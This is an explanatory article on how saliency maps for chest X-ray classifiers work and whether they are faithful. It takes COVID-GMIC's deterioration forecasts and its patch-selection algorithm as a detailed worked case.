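# Selecting regions of interest from saliency maps in chest X-ray models, and whether the highlighted regions show what the model uses

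## What is a saliency map, and what would make it faithful?

A saliency map is a grid of numbers laid over an image, meant to show how much each part of the image contributed to a model's output. Software usually draws the numbers as colours, so the map is also called a heatmap. Another name is "attribution map". Here the image is a chest X-ray and the output is a probability, such as the probability that the patient has pneumonia or will need intensive care within four days. Developers show these maps to clinicians hoping they will notice when a prediction relies on the wrong part of the image.

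Some models also use their maps to choose regions for closer analysis. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* (Shamout, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes COVID-GMIC, a New York University model that cuts out six patches where its maps have high values, analyses them in finer detail and shows them alongside the prediction. A clinician who studies those patches assumes that the prediction depends on them, but whether it does depends on the network's internal computation.

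### From X-ray to probability

Many chest X-ray models are convolutional neural networks. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe the standard layer, which slides a set of learned filters across its input. Each filter responds strongly where the input matches its pattern. A rectifier then replaces negative responses with zero, and in some layers a pooling step shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Later layers respond to more complex patterns. In the network they trained on photographs, the second layer responded to corners and edges, and the fifth responded to whole objects such as keyboards and dogs.

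Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) give the sizes for a typical X-ray model in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* The model is a DenseNet-121 trained on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It takes an X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels, which the last convolutional block turns into a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell holds 1,024 numbers, and each number gives the strength of one learned feature at that place. A cell lines up with a square 32 pixels wide, but its numbers depend on a wider area because every layer combines values from around each point.

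Three short steps lead from the grid to a probability. Write Aₖ(u,v) for the strength of feature k in the cell at row u and column v, and let the grid have H rows and W columns. The network averages each feature over all HW cells, which leaves 1,024 averages. A linear layer multiplies each average by a weight wₖ, adds the products and adds a constant b, the bias. The result is the class score z:

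z = b + Σₖ wₖ · (average of Aₖ over the grid)

Finally, the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts the score z into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. The network has a separate set of weights for each of 14 findings, so one pass over an X-ray yields 14 scores.

Training adjusts the filters and weights until the probabilities fit the labels. In the NIH data, software extracted those labels from radiologists' reports. The labels identify the findings in each X-ray but, for nearly all images, not their locations. Any cue that predicts a label therefore helps the network, wherever it appears in the image.

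The usual measure of a model's success is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The DenseNet-121 of Chapagai and colleagues averaged 0.847 over its 14 findings. The AUC covers every threshold, so it can stay high when the threshold in use is a bad one. On X-rays from Stanford, the same network had an AUC of 0.83 for oedema, or fluid in the lungs, but at the threshold tuned on NIH data it caught under 1% of the cases. The AUC also does not show which parts of the image a model uses. Two networks can rank patients equally well using quite different parts, and saliency maps are supposed to tell such networks apart.

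### How the main methods work

The oldest approach for deep image classifiers uses gradients. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) approximate the class score near a given image with a linear function. Its slopes are the derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel, and the map shows their size. Bright pixels are those that need the least change to move the score. The map therefore shows sensitivity, which differs from contribution. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, illustrate the difference with the regression y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The gradient consists of the weights w₁ and w₂, while the contributions to a particular y are w₁x₁ and w₂x₂. An input with a large weight but a value of zero contributes nothing. Pixel gradients also tend to be speckled, and *xAI-CV*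 (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) surveys later methods that clean them up, for example by averaging the maps of several slightly noisy copies of the image.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, which works on the coarse feature grid instead of the pixels. For each feature, it computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell in the grid and averages these gradients to get one weight. It then adds up the weighted features, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The method needs no retraining and applies to almost any convolutional network, which explains much of its popularity.

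Perturbation methods change the input and record what happens to the output. The simplest is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and plotted the probability of the correct class at each position. In one photograph of people with a dog, the strongest feature in the fifth layer responded to the people's faces, but the probability fell when the square covered the dog. So a strong internal response to a region doesn't prove that the output depends on that region.

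*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out many random combinations of them, and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. Each patch's weight in the linear model is its attribution, which is positive for evidence in favour of the class and negative for evidence against it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. SHAP adds the parts of the input one at a time, measures how much each changes the expected output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. The attributions add up exactly to the difference between the model's output and its average output. The exact calculation is rarely feasible. An X-ray with a part "missing" also has no natural meaning, so in practice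 SHAP fills the gap with values from other images. Chapagai and colleagues took these values from 50 NIH X-rays.

Vision transformers, a newer kind of network, cut the image into patches and let each patch draw information from the others in proportion to learned attention weights. Plotting those weights gives a map without extra computation. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, caution that raw attention shows only part of how information flows through the network and does not necessarily equal importance. Attention rollout combines the weights of successive layers to trace this flow. Because the attention weights are the same for every class the network can predict, other variants use gradients to make the map specific to one class.

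The last family of methods builds the map into the model. COVID-GMIC, for example, has a layer that gives each cell of its grid a value between 0 and 1 before the model chooses patches. Proponents often call such designs inherently interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), writing about language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that this is only a claim until someone tests it, and that built-in explanations should meet the same standard as explanations added afterwards.

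These methods can disagree even when none of them contains an error. Suppose a model outputs 1 if there is an opacity (a hazy white area) in either lung and 0 otherwise, and a patient has one in each. Covering either opacity alone leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both a value of zero. SHAP gives each one half, because whichever opacity is added first raises the output from 0 to 1. Any heatmap has to reduce the rule that either opacity is enough to one number per location. Jacovi and Goldberg attribute this difficulty to a general assumption behind heatmaps, that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. On real photographs, Selvaraju and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.254 between Grad-CAM and occlusion maps, which was still higher than for the older methods they compared.

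### The class activation map

For one common design the relation between map and prediction is exact. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, considered networks that end, like the DenseNet-121 above, in average pooling followed by a linear layer. They defined the class activation map as

M(u,v) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u,v)

In words: take the features present in one cell and weight each by its importance for the finding. To see how the map relates to the score, write out the average in the formula for z and move the bias to the left:

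z − b = Σₖ wₖ · (1/HW) Σᵤ,ᵥ Aₖ(u,v)

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so the sum over features can come first. That inner sum is M(u,v). Multiplying both sides by HW gives

Σᵤ,ᵥ M(u,v) = HW(z − b)

The cells of the map add up to the class score, apart from the bias and a constant factor. Zhou and colleagues summed the features where later networks average them, and set the bias to zero, so their map adds up to the score itself. Chapagai and colleagues point out that the map therefore shows how evidence already included in the score is distributed across the image, so a bright map beside a high score doesn't independently confirm the finding.

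Grad-CAM gives nearly the same map for these networks. The gradient of z with respect to Aₖ(u,v) is wₖ/HW in every cell, so averaging it over the grid loses nothing, and Grad-CAM equals M divided by HW, with negative cells set to zero. In a 2 by 2 grid where M has the values 3, 1, 0 and −2, the sum is 2, and dividing by the four cells gives z − b = 0.5. Apart from the constant factor, Grad-CAM displays 3, 1, 0 and 0, so the cell that counted against the finding looks the same as the cell that contributed nothing. The table varies only that fourth cell and assumes a bias of −1.

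| Fourth cell of M | Sum of M | z − b | Probability | Grad-CAM displays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 3, 1, 0, 0 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 3, 1, 0, 0 |
| −6 | −2 | −0.5 | 0.18 | 3, 1, 0, 0 |

Three X-rays with quite different predictions produce the same picture. Most software also rescales the map so that the brightest cell is always fully red, which removes even more information. Doubling the value of every cell doubles z − b but leaves the display unchanged.

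Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because they wanted to see what supports a class, and in a photograph of a cat and a dog the cells that count against "cat" probably belong to the dog. The researchers also observed that maps with the negative values included outlined the object less well. Neither reason applies easily to an X-ray, where a clinician might well want to know that a clear lung base counts against fluid around the lung. A variant in the same paper recovers this evidence by reversing the sign of the gradient, and in the 2 by 2 example it would display 0, 0, 0 and 2.

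Grad-CAM can go wrong more seriously with other network endings. Draelos and Carin examined networks that skip the average pooling and give every feature a separate weight in every cell. In such a network, a feature with strengths 4 and 2 in two cells, and weights 0 and 3, contributes 0 and 6 to the score. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 1.5 and displays 6 and 3, so its map peaks on the cell that contributed nothing. Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies strength by weight in each cell before adding, and returns 0 and 6. They prove that it matches the score calculation for any convolutional network that ends in a single linear layer, provided the map comes from the last convolutional layer. With average pooling, HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and the original class activation map coincide.

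Even the exact cases hold only on the feature grid. Stretching a 10 by 10 grid over 320 by 320 pixels assumes that each cell's content comes only from the pixels beneath it, but cells also take in surrounding pixels. The identity also doesn't explain why a feature is strong. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a saliency map marks a region without showing which concept the model has found there, so a highlight over the lower lung could reflect consolidation or just brightness.

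### Faithful, plausible, well localised

A saliency map can be judged on three separate criteria. Faithfulness is how well it identifies what the model's output depends on. Poolpol and colleagues set a strict ideal, in which the map marks all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Plausibility is how right the map looks to a human expert. Localisation is how closely the highlighted regions match the places where radiologists mark disease.

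On a good model's easy cases the three usually go together, which makes them easy to confuse. They come apart when the model is flawed. Draelos and Carin mention networks that predicted pneumonia from metal tokens, the small markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right. Imagine an X-ray with such a token near the shoulder and pneumonia in the right lower lung, and a model whose output depends on the token alone. Here are three maps that a saliency method might produce for it:

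| What the map highlights | Faithful | Plausible | Localises the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| The metal token | Yes | No | No |
| The pneumonia in the right lower lung | No | Yes | Yes |
| A faint haze in the left lower lung | No | Yes | No |

The second map is the dangerous one because the diagnosis is correct and the highlighted area is diseased, so a radiologist would have good reason to trust a model that will fail at a hospital with different tokens. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, which they think may be the worst case. Such an explanation can also arise without any intent to persuade. Poolpol and colleagues note that a heatmap may overlap a lesion merely because of the image's structure, the preprocessing or the network's built-in tendencies.

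A model can rely on a feature that has no particular location in the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which no set of patches can explain because the tint covers the whole picture. A chest X-ray model could similarly rely on overall exposure, which differs between machines.

A faithful map of a bad model should look wrong, because it shows what the model actually uses. If the model depends on the token, the map should highlight the token, and a map that highlighted the lungs instead would hide the defect. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses in photographs, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced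 test set rose from 82% to 90%. Someone who had graded the first maps by how well they outlined stethoscopes and white coats would have scored them poorly and blamed the maps for a fault in the model.

For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human-drawn reference answers. Experts need the map because they do not know what the model depends on, so they can judge only whether the map is plausible. Better decisions by users do not prove that a map is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when a text model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

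No explanation simple enough to look at can be perfectly faithful. Selvaraju and colleagues observe that a fully faithful explanation would be a complete description of the network, and Jacovi and Goldberg accordingly call for measuring degrees of faithfulness for a given model, task and kind of input. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available proxies rest on different assumptions. For saliency maps, the main proxies are altering the model to see whether the map changes and removing the highlighted regions to see whether the prediction changes.

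## How does COVID-GMIC predict deterioration from a chest X-ray?

COVID-GMIC predicts whether a COVID-19 patient will deteriorate in the days after a chest X-ray. Deterioration means intubation, admission to intensive care, or death in hospital. If a patient has more than one of these events, the first counts. The model gives separate probabilities that the patient will deteriorate within 24, 48, 72 or 96 hours of the X-ray. Shamout and colleagues chose the three events with radiologists and front-line physicians at NYU Langone Health, the hospital system that supplied the data. They wanted the predictions to help crowded emergency departments decide which patients to treat first.

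A heatmap for a forecast is harder to check than one for a diagnosis, because radiologists can outline pneumonia on an X-ray but not a future event such as intubation. The visible extent of disease also doesn't reliably indicate how soon a patient will deteriorate. Among the patients whose X-rays Shamout and colleagues print, a 74-year-old man had milder lung findings than a 66-year-old man and a 99-year-old woman, but he needed intubation after 24 hours. The 66-year-old deteriorated after 72 hours and the 99-year-old after 48.

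### The patients and the labels

The initial dataset had 19,957 X-ray exams from 4,722 patients who tested positive for COVID-19 between 3 March and 13 May 2020. Shamout and colleagues removed 6,260 exams taken after an adverse event and 187 exams of patients already on a ventilator, because a model could score well on those without forecasting anything. They also removed 5,213 exams of patients who were still in hospital on 13 May. After further exclusions, the training set had 5,617 images from 2,943 patients, and the test set had 832 images from 718 other patients. The abstract describes a system "trained using data from 3,661 patients", but that number includes the patients in the test set.

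The test set contains only X-rays from the emergency department, where the developers intended the model to be used. The training set also includes X-rays of patients already on the wards. In the test set, 9.6% of exams were followed by deterioration within 24 hours, 13.1% within 48, 16.9% within 72 and 20.3% within 96.

Each image has four yes-or-no labels, one per time window. The labels are nested, since a patient who deteriorates within 24 hours has also done so within 96. Like the NIH labels, they don't give locations in the image.

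### A design from mammography

GMIC, the Globally-Aware Multiple Instance Classifier, began as a model for breast cancer screening. In *Globally-Aware Multiple Instance Classifier for Breast Cancer Screening*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2019) worked with mammograms of 2,944 by 1,920 pixels, in which details that matter for diagnosis can be a few pixels wide. Shrinking the image loses those details, but a large network working at full resolution needs too much memory. So they used a narrow network to produce coarse maps from the whole image, and a second network to analyze six patches of 256 by 256 pixels in detail.

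"Multiple instance" means learning from a label that applies to a whole set of items and doesn't identify which item is responsible. In GMIC, the items are image patches, and the label indicates only whether the breast contains a benign or malignant finding. On malignant findings, GMIC reached an AUC of 0.900, compared with 0.827 for an ordinary network that processed the whole mammogram. In a separate comparison, an ensemble of five GMIC models reached an AUC of 0.876, while 14 radiologists averaged 0.778.

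The first GMIC averaged the prediction from the whole image and the prediction from the patches. *An interpretable classifier for high-resolution breast cancer screening images* (2020), from the same group, replaced the average with a learned layer that combines the two sources, and COVID-GMIC uses the same layer. According to the documentation for the 2020 model's public code, that model uses 78% less graphics memory than ResNet-34, a standard network, and runs about four times as fast.

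COVID-GMIC works on chest X-rays of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so a 256-pixel patch covers about 6% of the image, compared with about 1% of a mammogram. COVID-19 also tends to affect a wider area than a small tumour does. Shamout and colleagues nevertheless argue that shrinking X-rays may blur useful patterns, such as opacities at the base of the lungs.

### From the image to four maps

Software first crops the empty margin from the X-ray and rescales the rest to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The global network, a ResNet-18, then turns the image into a 32-by-32 grid of cells with 512 features each. Each cell corresponds to a square of the image 32 pixels wide.

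Next comes a 1 by 1 convolution, a layer that takes the same weighted sum of features in every cell without looking at the neighbouring cells. It has one set of weights per time window. Let wₜₖ be the weight of feature k for window t. With the feature strengths Aₖ(u,v) written as before, the saliency map for window t is

Sₜ(u,v) = σ( Σₖ wₜₖ Aₖ(u,v) )

where σ is the sigmoid function. The sum inside the brackets has the same form as the class activation map, but here the sigmoid acts on each cell before the model combines the cells. Sums of 3, 0 and −2 become map values of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.12. A cell therefore can't count against deterioration by taking a negative value, as it could in a class activation map. The most it can do is stay close to zero.

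The model turns each map into a prediction by averaging its highest cells. Let Hₜ be the set holding the top r% of cells in the map for window t, and |Hₜ| the number of cells in it. The global prediction is

Gₜ = (1/|Hₜ|) · Σ Sₜ(u,v), summed over the cells in Hₜ

If a map has four cells with values 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, averaging all four gives 0.45, taking the maximum gives 0.9, and averaging the top half gives 0.75. Shen and colleagues chose to average only the top cells as a compromise, because most of a medical image is background, which dilutes a plain average, while the maximum sends a training signal to only one cell at a time, which makes learning slow and unstable.

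The value of r matters a good deal, but its unit is unclear. Shamout and colleagues define Hₜ as the top "r%" of values but report trying values of r from 0.2 to 0.8. If these are percentages, as written, the global prediction uses between two and eight of the 1,024 cells. If they are fractions, it uses 20% to 80% of the cells, or between 205 and 819. The preprint and the published article have the same wording. The mammography papers provide some evidence that r is a fraction. Shen and colleagues searched from e⁻⁵ to e⁻¹·⁵, about 0.007 to 0.22, and *An interpretable classifier for high-resolution breast cancer screening images* gives a very similar range as 1% to 20%.

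If r is a fraction, a small finding can have little effect on the global prediction. Ten cells with the maximum value of 1 would add only about 0.05 to an average over 205 cells. In that case, training rewards maps that highlight at least a fifth of the image for patients who deteriorate, so the size of a highlighted area depends partly on r. Shen and colleagues found the opposite effect in mammography, where one map covered only part of a large tumour. They attributed this to the fixed threshold, which cannot suit lesions of every size.

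### Patches, attention and the final prediction

A greedy procedure uses the four maps together to choose where the model cuts out its six region-of-interest (ROI) patches. Patch width is the second unclear detail. The main text gives 224 pixels in both the preprint and the published article, but the preprint's supplement gives 256 "in all experiments". Both widths fit the grid exactly, at seven and eight cells. For the cutting step, 256 pixels seems more likely because that figure appears with the selection algorithm and matches both mammography papers. The model might then shrink each patch to 224 pixels, a common input size for such networks, but Shamout and colleagues describe no such step.

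A second ResNet-18, the local network, reads each patch and summarises it in a vector of 512 numbers. Call the vector for patch j hⱼ. The model then has to decide how much each patch should count, and for this it uses gated attention, which *An interpretable classifier* credits to Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018). It first gives every patch a raw score

sⱼ = wᵀ[ tanh(V hⱼ) ⊙ σ(U hⱼ) ]

Here V and U are learned matrices, w is a learned vector, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The tanh part produces values between −1 and 1, and the sigmoid part acts as a gate that lets each value through or shrinks it towards zero. The raw scores then become attention scores, which are positive and add up to one:

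αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

The model averages the six patch vectors with these weights, q = Σⱼ αⱼ hⱼ, and a linear layer with a sigmoid turns q into four local predictions Lₜ.

In one printed example, two patches at the base of the lungs have attention scores of 0.49 and 0.46, which leaves 0.05 for the other four. A score of 0.49 means that a patch supplies about half the weight in the average, but not that it accounts for half the risk. The six scores add up to one even for a patient who is about to go home, and a patch can have a high score because it looks reassuring. Each patch also has only one score for all four time windows, although each window has its own map.

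The first patch the model chooses does not always have the highest attention score. In another example, the fourth patch chosen has the highest score and covers a dense consolidation (an area where fluid or other material has replaced the air) in the upper right lung. Shamout and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the maps missed this consolidation, but in the published article they point out that the fourth patch covers it.

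The last step, the fusion module, combines the patches with the whole image. For each of the 512 features in the global grid, the model takes the maximum over all 1,024 cells. It joins these maxima, m, to the patch summary q and feeds all 1,024 numbers into a final linear layer. Apart from a constant, the final prediction is

Fₜ = σ( cₜ · [m, q] )

where cₜ holds the learned weights for window t. Fₜ is the output that the developers report as COVID-GMIC's prediction.

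The saliency maps do not appear in this formula and affect the final prediction only by determining which patches the local network processes. The other half of the final layer's input comes directly from the feature grid, and each maximum can come from any cell, including one that lies outside all six patches and has low values on all four maps. A strong response to a marker in the corner of the film could therefore affect the prediction without being highlighted for the clinician.

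### Training

Training adjusts all parts of the network together to reduce a single quantity, the loss. Write yₜ for the label of window t, with 1 for deterioration and 0 for none. The loss for one image is

Loss = ¼ Σₜ [ BCE(yₜ, Gₜ) + BCE(yₜ, Lₜ) + BCE(yₜ, Fₜ) + β Σᵤ,ᵥ Sₜ(u,v) ]

BCE is binary cross-entropy, −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p), which penalises confident mistakes heavily. For a patient who deteriorates, the loss is 0.11 if the prediction is 0.9 and 2.30 if it is 0.1.

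The last term, the sparsity penalty, adds up every cell in the map and multiplies the total by a constant β, so each bright cell increases the loss. Cells outside the top r% add to the penalty without contributing to the global prediction, so training pushes them towards zero. The developers tried values of β from 0.000004 to 0.004. For a map with every cell at 0.5, the penalty would be 0.002 at the low end and 2.05 at the high end, nearly as much as the loss from the badly wrong prediction above. The choice of β therefore partly determines how much of a map stays dark.

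The loss has separate terms for the global and local predictions because cutting out a patch is an all-or-nothing choice. Shen and colleagues explain that the gradient from the patch prediction cannot flow back through that choice to the network that makes the maps. In COVID-GMIC, the gradient from the fusion term does reach the global network's features through the maxima m, but it doesn't reach the weights wₜₖ that turn those features into maps. Those weights are trained only through the global prediction and the sparsity penalty, so if a chosen patch is useless, no error signal corrects the maps used to choose it. Shen and colleagues listed such a signal as future work.

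Because they had only 5,617 training images, the developers first trained the network to recognise 14 findings in ChestX-ray14, the public NIH collection of over 100,000 X-rays, and then continued training on the COVID-19 data. For predicting deterioration within 96 hours, this raised the AUC to 0.738, from 0.708 when training from scratch. Starting from a network trained on everyday photographs did almost as well, at 0.737.

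Shamout and colleagues tried 30 random combinations of settings, trained each on three random splits of the data, and kept the nine models from the best three combinations. At test time they fed the models ten altered versions of every X-ray, such as rotated or shifted ones, and averaged the results. A reported prediction is thus an average over up to 90 passes through a network. Each pass produces its own maps and six patches, so any one set of patches comes from a small part of the calculation behind the reported number.

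### How well the model predicts

Shamout and colleagues compared COVID-GMIC with DenseNet-121, the ordinary chest X-ray network, and with two models that never see the image. One is a logistic regression. The other, COVID-GBM, is a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees. Its 58 inputs include age, weight, vital signs such as oxygen saturation, and laboratory results. These are the AUCs on the test set:

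| Model | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-GMIC, 1,024 pixels | 0.695 | 0.716 | 0.717 | 0.738 |
| DenseNet-121, 224 pixels | 0.687 | 0.709 | 0.710 | 0.736 |
| DenseNet-121, 256 pixels | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.719 | 0.748 |
| Logistic regression, clinical data | 0.698 | 0.699 | 0.712 | 0.728 |
| COVID-GBM, clinical data | 0.747 | 0.739 | 0.750 | 0.770 |
| COVID-GMIC and COVID-GBM together | 0.765 | 0.749 | 0.769 | 0.786 |

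COVID-GMIC and DenseNet-121 predict about equally well. DenseNet is slightly ahead in every window at 256 pixels and slightly behind at 224, but these gaps are much smaller than the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for COVID-GMIC's AUC at 96 hours runs from 0.695 to 0.785. Halving the width of COVID-GMIC's input to 512 pixels changes each AUC by at most 0.005.

DenseNet-121 predicts deterioration as well as COVID-GMIC does, using the whole X-ray at a quarter of the width. This result gives little support to the reason for building GMIC in mammography, that close reading of small patches makes predictions more accurate. The case for COVID-GMIC over DenseNet-121 therefore rests on the maps and patches it shows. Shamout and colleagues describe the architecture as inherently interpretable, and they judged its maps by eye.

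COVID-GBM, which uses clinical data, predicts deterioration at least as well as COVID-GMIC, which uses the X-ray. Shamout and colleagues caution that the two models' scores are not directly comparable, because the models use different sets of examples from the same patients. Some causes of deterioration, such as strokes and clots outside the lungs, may not show on a chest X-ray.

The combined system takes a weighted average, λ times the COVID-GMIC probability plus (1 − λ) times the COVID-GBM probability. The developers selected λ on held-out training data, and the best values were 0.74, 0.81, 0.62 and 0.64 for the four windows. Suppose the image model gives a 96-hour risk of 0.50 and the clinical model gives 0.20. The combined risk is 0.64 × 0.50 + 0.36 × 0.20, or about 0.39. The heatmaps can't explain the drop from 0.50 to 0.39, because it came from blood tests and vital signs.

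Two chest radiologists from NYU Langone, with 3 and 17 years of experience, made the same forecasts for 200 frontal X-rays, each from a different patient. Half came from patients who deteriorated within 96 hours. The radiologists saw no clinical data. Their AUCs and the model's were as follows:

| Forecaster | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist with 3 years | 0.613 | 0.645 | 0.691 | 0.740 |
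| Radiologist with 17 years | 0.637 | 0.636 | 0.658 | 0.713 |
| Both radiologists combined | 0.642 | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.741 |
| COVID-GMIC | 0.642 | 0.701 | 0.751 | 0.808 |

The model's lead grows as the window lengthens, but the confidence intervals still overlap at 96 hours (0.75 to 0.87 for the model, 0.678 to 0.809 for the combined radiologists). Forecasting deterioration was also an unfamiliar task in spring 2020. Shamout and colleagues suggest that the model did better because clinicians did not yet know which patterns in the lungs predict decline, as opposed to which indicate severe disease. If they are right, a radiologist's judgment of which regions matter is a poor check on this model's maps. The study compared the model with the radiologists but did not test whether the maps help a radiologist forecast better.

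When the article came out in May 2021, NYU Langone Health's *Artificial Intelligence Tool Uses Chest X-Rays to Differentiate Worst Cases of COVID-19* announced that the program predicted life-threatening complications within four days "with up to 80 percent accuracy". The article reports AUCs, which measure ranking, rather than accuracy, which is the share of correct yes-or-no answers. An accuracy of 80% would be barely better than that of a program that always answered "no", which would be right 79.7% of the time because 20.3% of test exams preceded deterioration within 96 hours.

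### The risk curve, the hospital trial and a successor

A variant, COVID-GMIC-DRC, produces a deterioration risk curve for each patient. It divides the time after the X-ray at 3, 12, 24, 48, 72, 96, 144 and 192 hours and estimates, for each interval, the probability of an adverse event given that none has happened yet. If these probabilities are 0.05 and 0.10 for the first two intervals, the risk by 12 hours is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145. The curve therefore never falls over time. The main model computes its four probabilities separately, so it could in principle give a higher risk for 24 hours than for 48. At 96 hours, the variant ordered pairs of deteriorating patients correctly 71.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% for a DenseNet-121 version.

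The NYU team also ran a different system live in the hospital from 22 May to 24 June 2020. It was an ensemble of 15 DenseNet-121 models, which does not produce COVID-GMIC's maps or patches, and its forecasts did not affect care. Over 375 exams, its AUC for predicting deterioration within 96 hours was 0.717, compared with 0.748 on earlier patients. Conditions had changed by then. Only 10.1% of the exams preceded deterioration, and most of the events were admissions to intensive care, whereas deaths had been the most common event in the test set. The trial showed that such software could produce a forecast in about two seconds on ordinary processors, but it provided no evidence on how clinicians respond to COVID-GMIC's patches.

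COVID-GMIC takes one X-ray at a time, so it cannot detect whether a patient's lungs are getting better or worse. *New AI research to help predict COVID-19 resource needs*, by Sriram, Muckley and colleagues at Facebook AI and NYU, presents models for the same four time windows, some of which address this limitation by using a series of X-rays from the same patient. The team trained the models with 26,838 X-rays from 4,914 patients and released the pretrained networks so that other hospitals could adapt them to their own patients with a single graphics processor.

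## How are the maps for several time windows turned into a ranked set of patches?

COVID-GMIC makes four saliency maps for each X-ray, one per time window, but cuts out a single set of six patches. A short algorithm in the supplement of Shamout and colleagues selects the patches from the maps. It has no learned parts, so anyone with the four maps could work out by hand which patches the model chooses, and could prove what the algorithm does and does not guarantee. The NYU group took it almost unchanged from its mammography model, where it combined a map for benign findings with a map for malignant ones.

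### The algorithm step by step

The input is the four maps, each with 32 by 32 cells, and the number of patches, which is six.

1. Rescale each map so that its lowest cell becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This is min-max normalisation. For the map Sₜ of window t, the new value of a cell is Nₜ(u,v) = (Sₜ(u,v) − min Sₜ) / (max Sₜ − min Sₜ).
2. Add the four normalised maps cell by cell. The result is one map, T, with values between 0 and 4.
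3. Score every possible patch position. A patch of 256 pixels corresponds to 8 by 8 cells, and a square of that size can start in any of 25 rows and 25 columns, which gives 625 positions. The score of a position is the sum of T over its 64 cells.
4. Take the position with the highest score and record where it lies on the X-ray.
5. Set those 64 cells of T to zero.
6. Go back to step 3 until there are six patches.

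A square that starts at row 9 and column 17 of the grid becomes the patch covering pixel rows 257 to 512 and columns 513 to 768. Patches can therefore only move in steps of 32 pixels. With a patch width of 224 pixels there are 676 positions, but the procedure is the same.

This procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best remaining option at each step and never revises an earlier choice. Without the zeroing in step 5, it would choose the same square in all six rounds.

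Because the score is a sum, a wide faint area can score higher than a small bright one. On a single map, a square in which every cell has the value 0.3 scores 19.2, while a square with four cells at 1 and the rest at 0 scores 4. Summing suits widespread disease such as COVID-19 pneumonia better than it suits a small nodule.

### A worked example

A smaller version of the problem fits on the page. Suppose that the maps have 5 by 5 cells, that a patch covers 2 by 2 cells, and that there are only two windows, 24 and 96 hours. There are then 16 possible positions. These are the raw values of the 96-hour map:

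| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let every value in the 24-hour map be one twentieth of this, so that its brightest cells are at 0.04. Normalisation divides the first map by 0.80 and the second by 0.04, and both turn into the same map, with values of 1, 0.5 and 0.375. Their sum, T, is:

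| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first patch is the bright block in rows 2 and 3 and columns 2 and 3, with a score of 8. After the algorithm sets those four cells to zero, only three nonzero cells remain. The square in rows 3 and 4 and columns 3 and 4 contains all three and scores 0 + 1 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.75. It overlaps the first patch at row 3, column 3. The best squares that don't overlap the first patch (rows 3 and 4, columns 4 and 5, or rows 4 and 5, columns 3 and 4) score only 1.75, so the algorithm chooses the overlapping square as the second patch.

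After the algorithm chooses two patches, every cell of T is zero, so if it had to choose a third, all 16 positions would tie and the choice would depend on how the software breaks ties. The published algorithm has no rule for stopping early, so every patient gets six patches, however little the maps contain.

### What normalisation removes

The two maps in the example describe very different risks. If the model's global prediction is the average of the top fifth of the cells (five cells here), it is 0.72 for 96 hours and 0.036 for 24 hours. Normalisation makes the maps identical, so the choice of patches doesn't reflect this difference.

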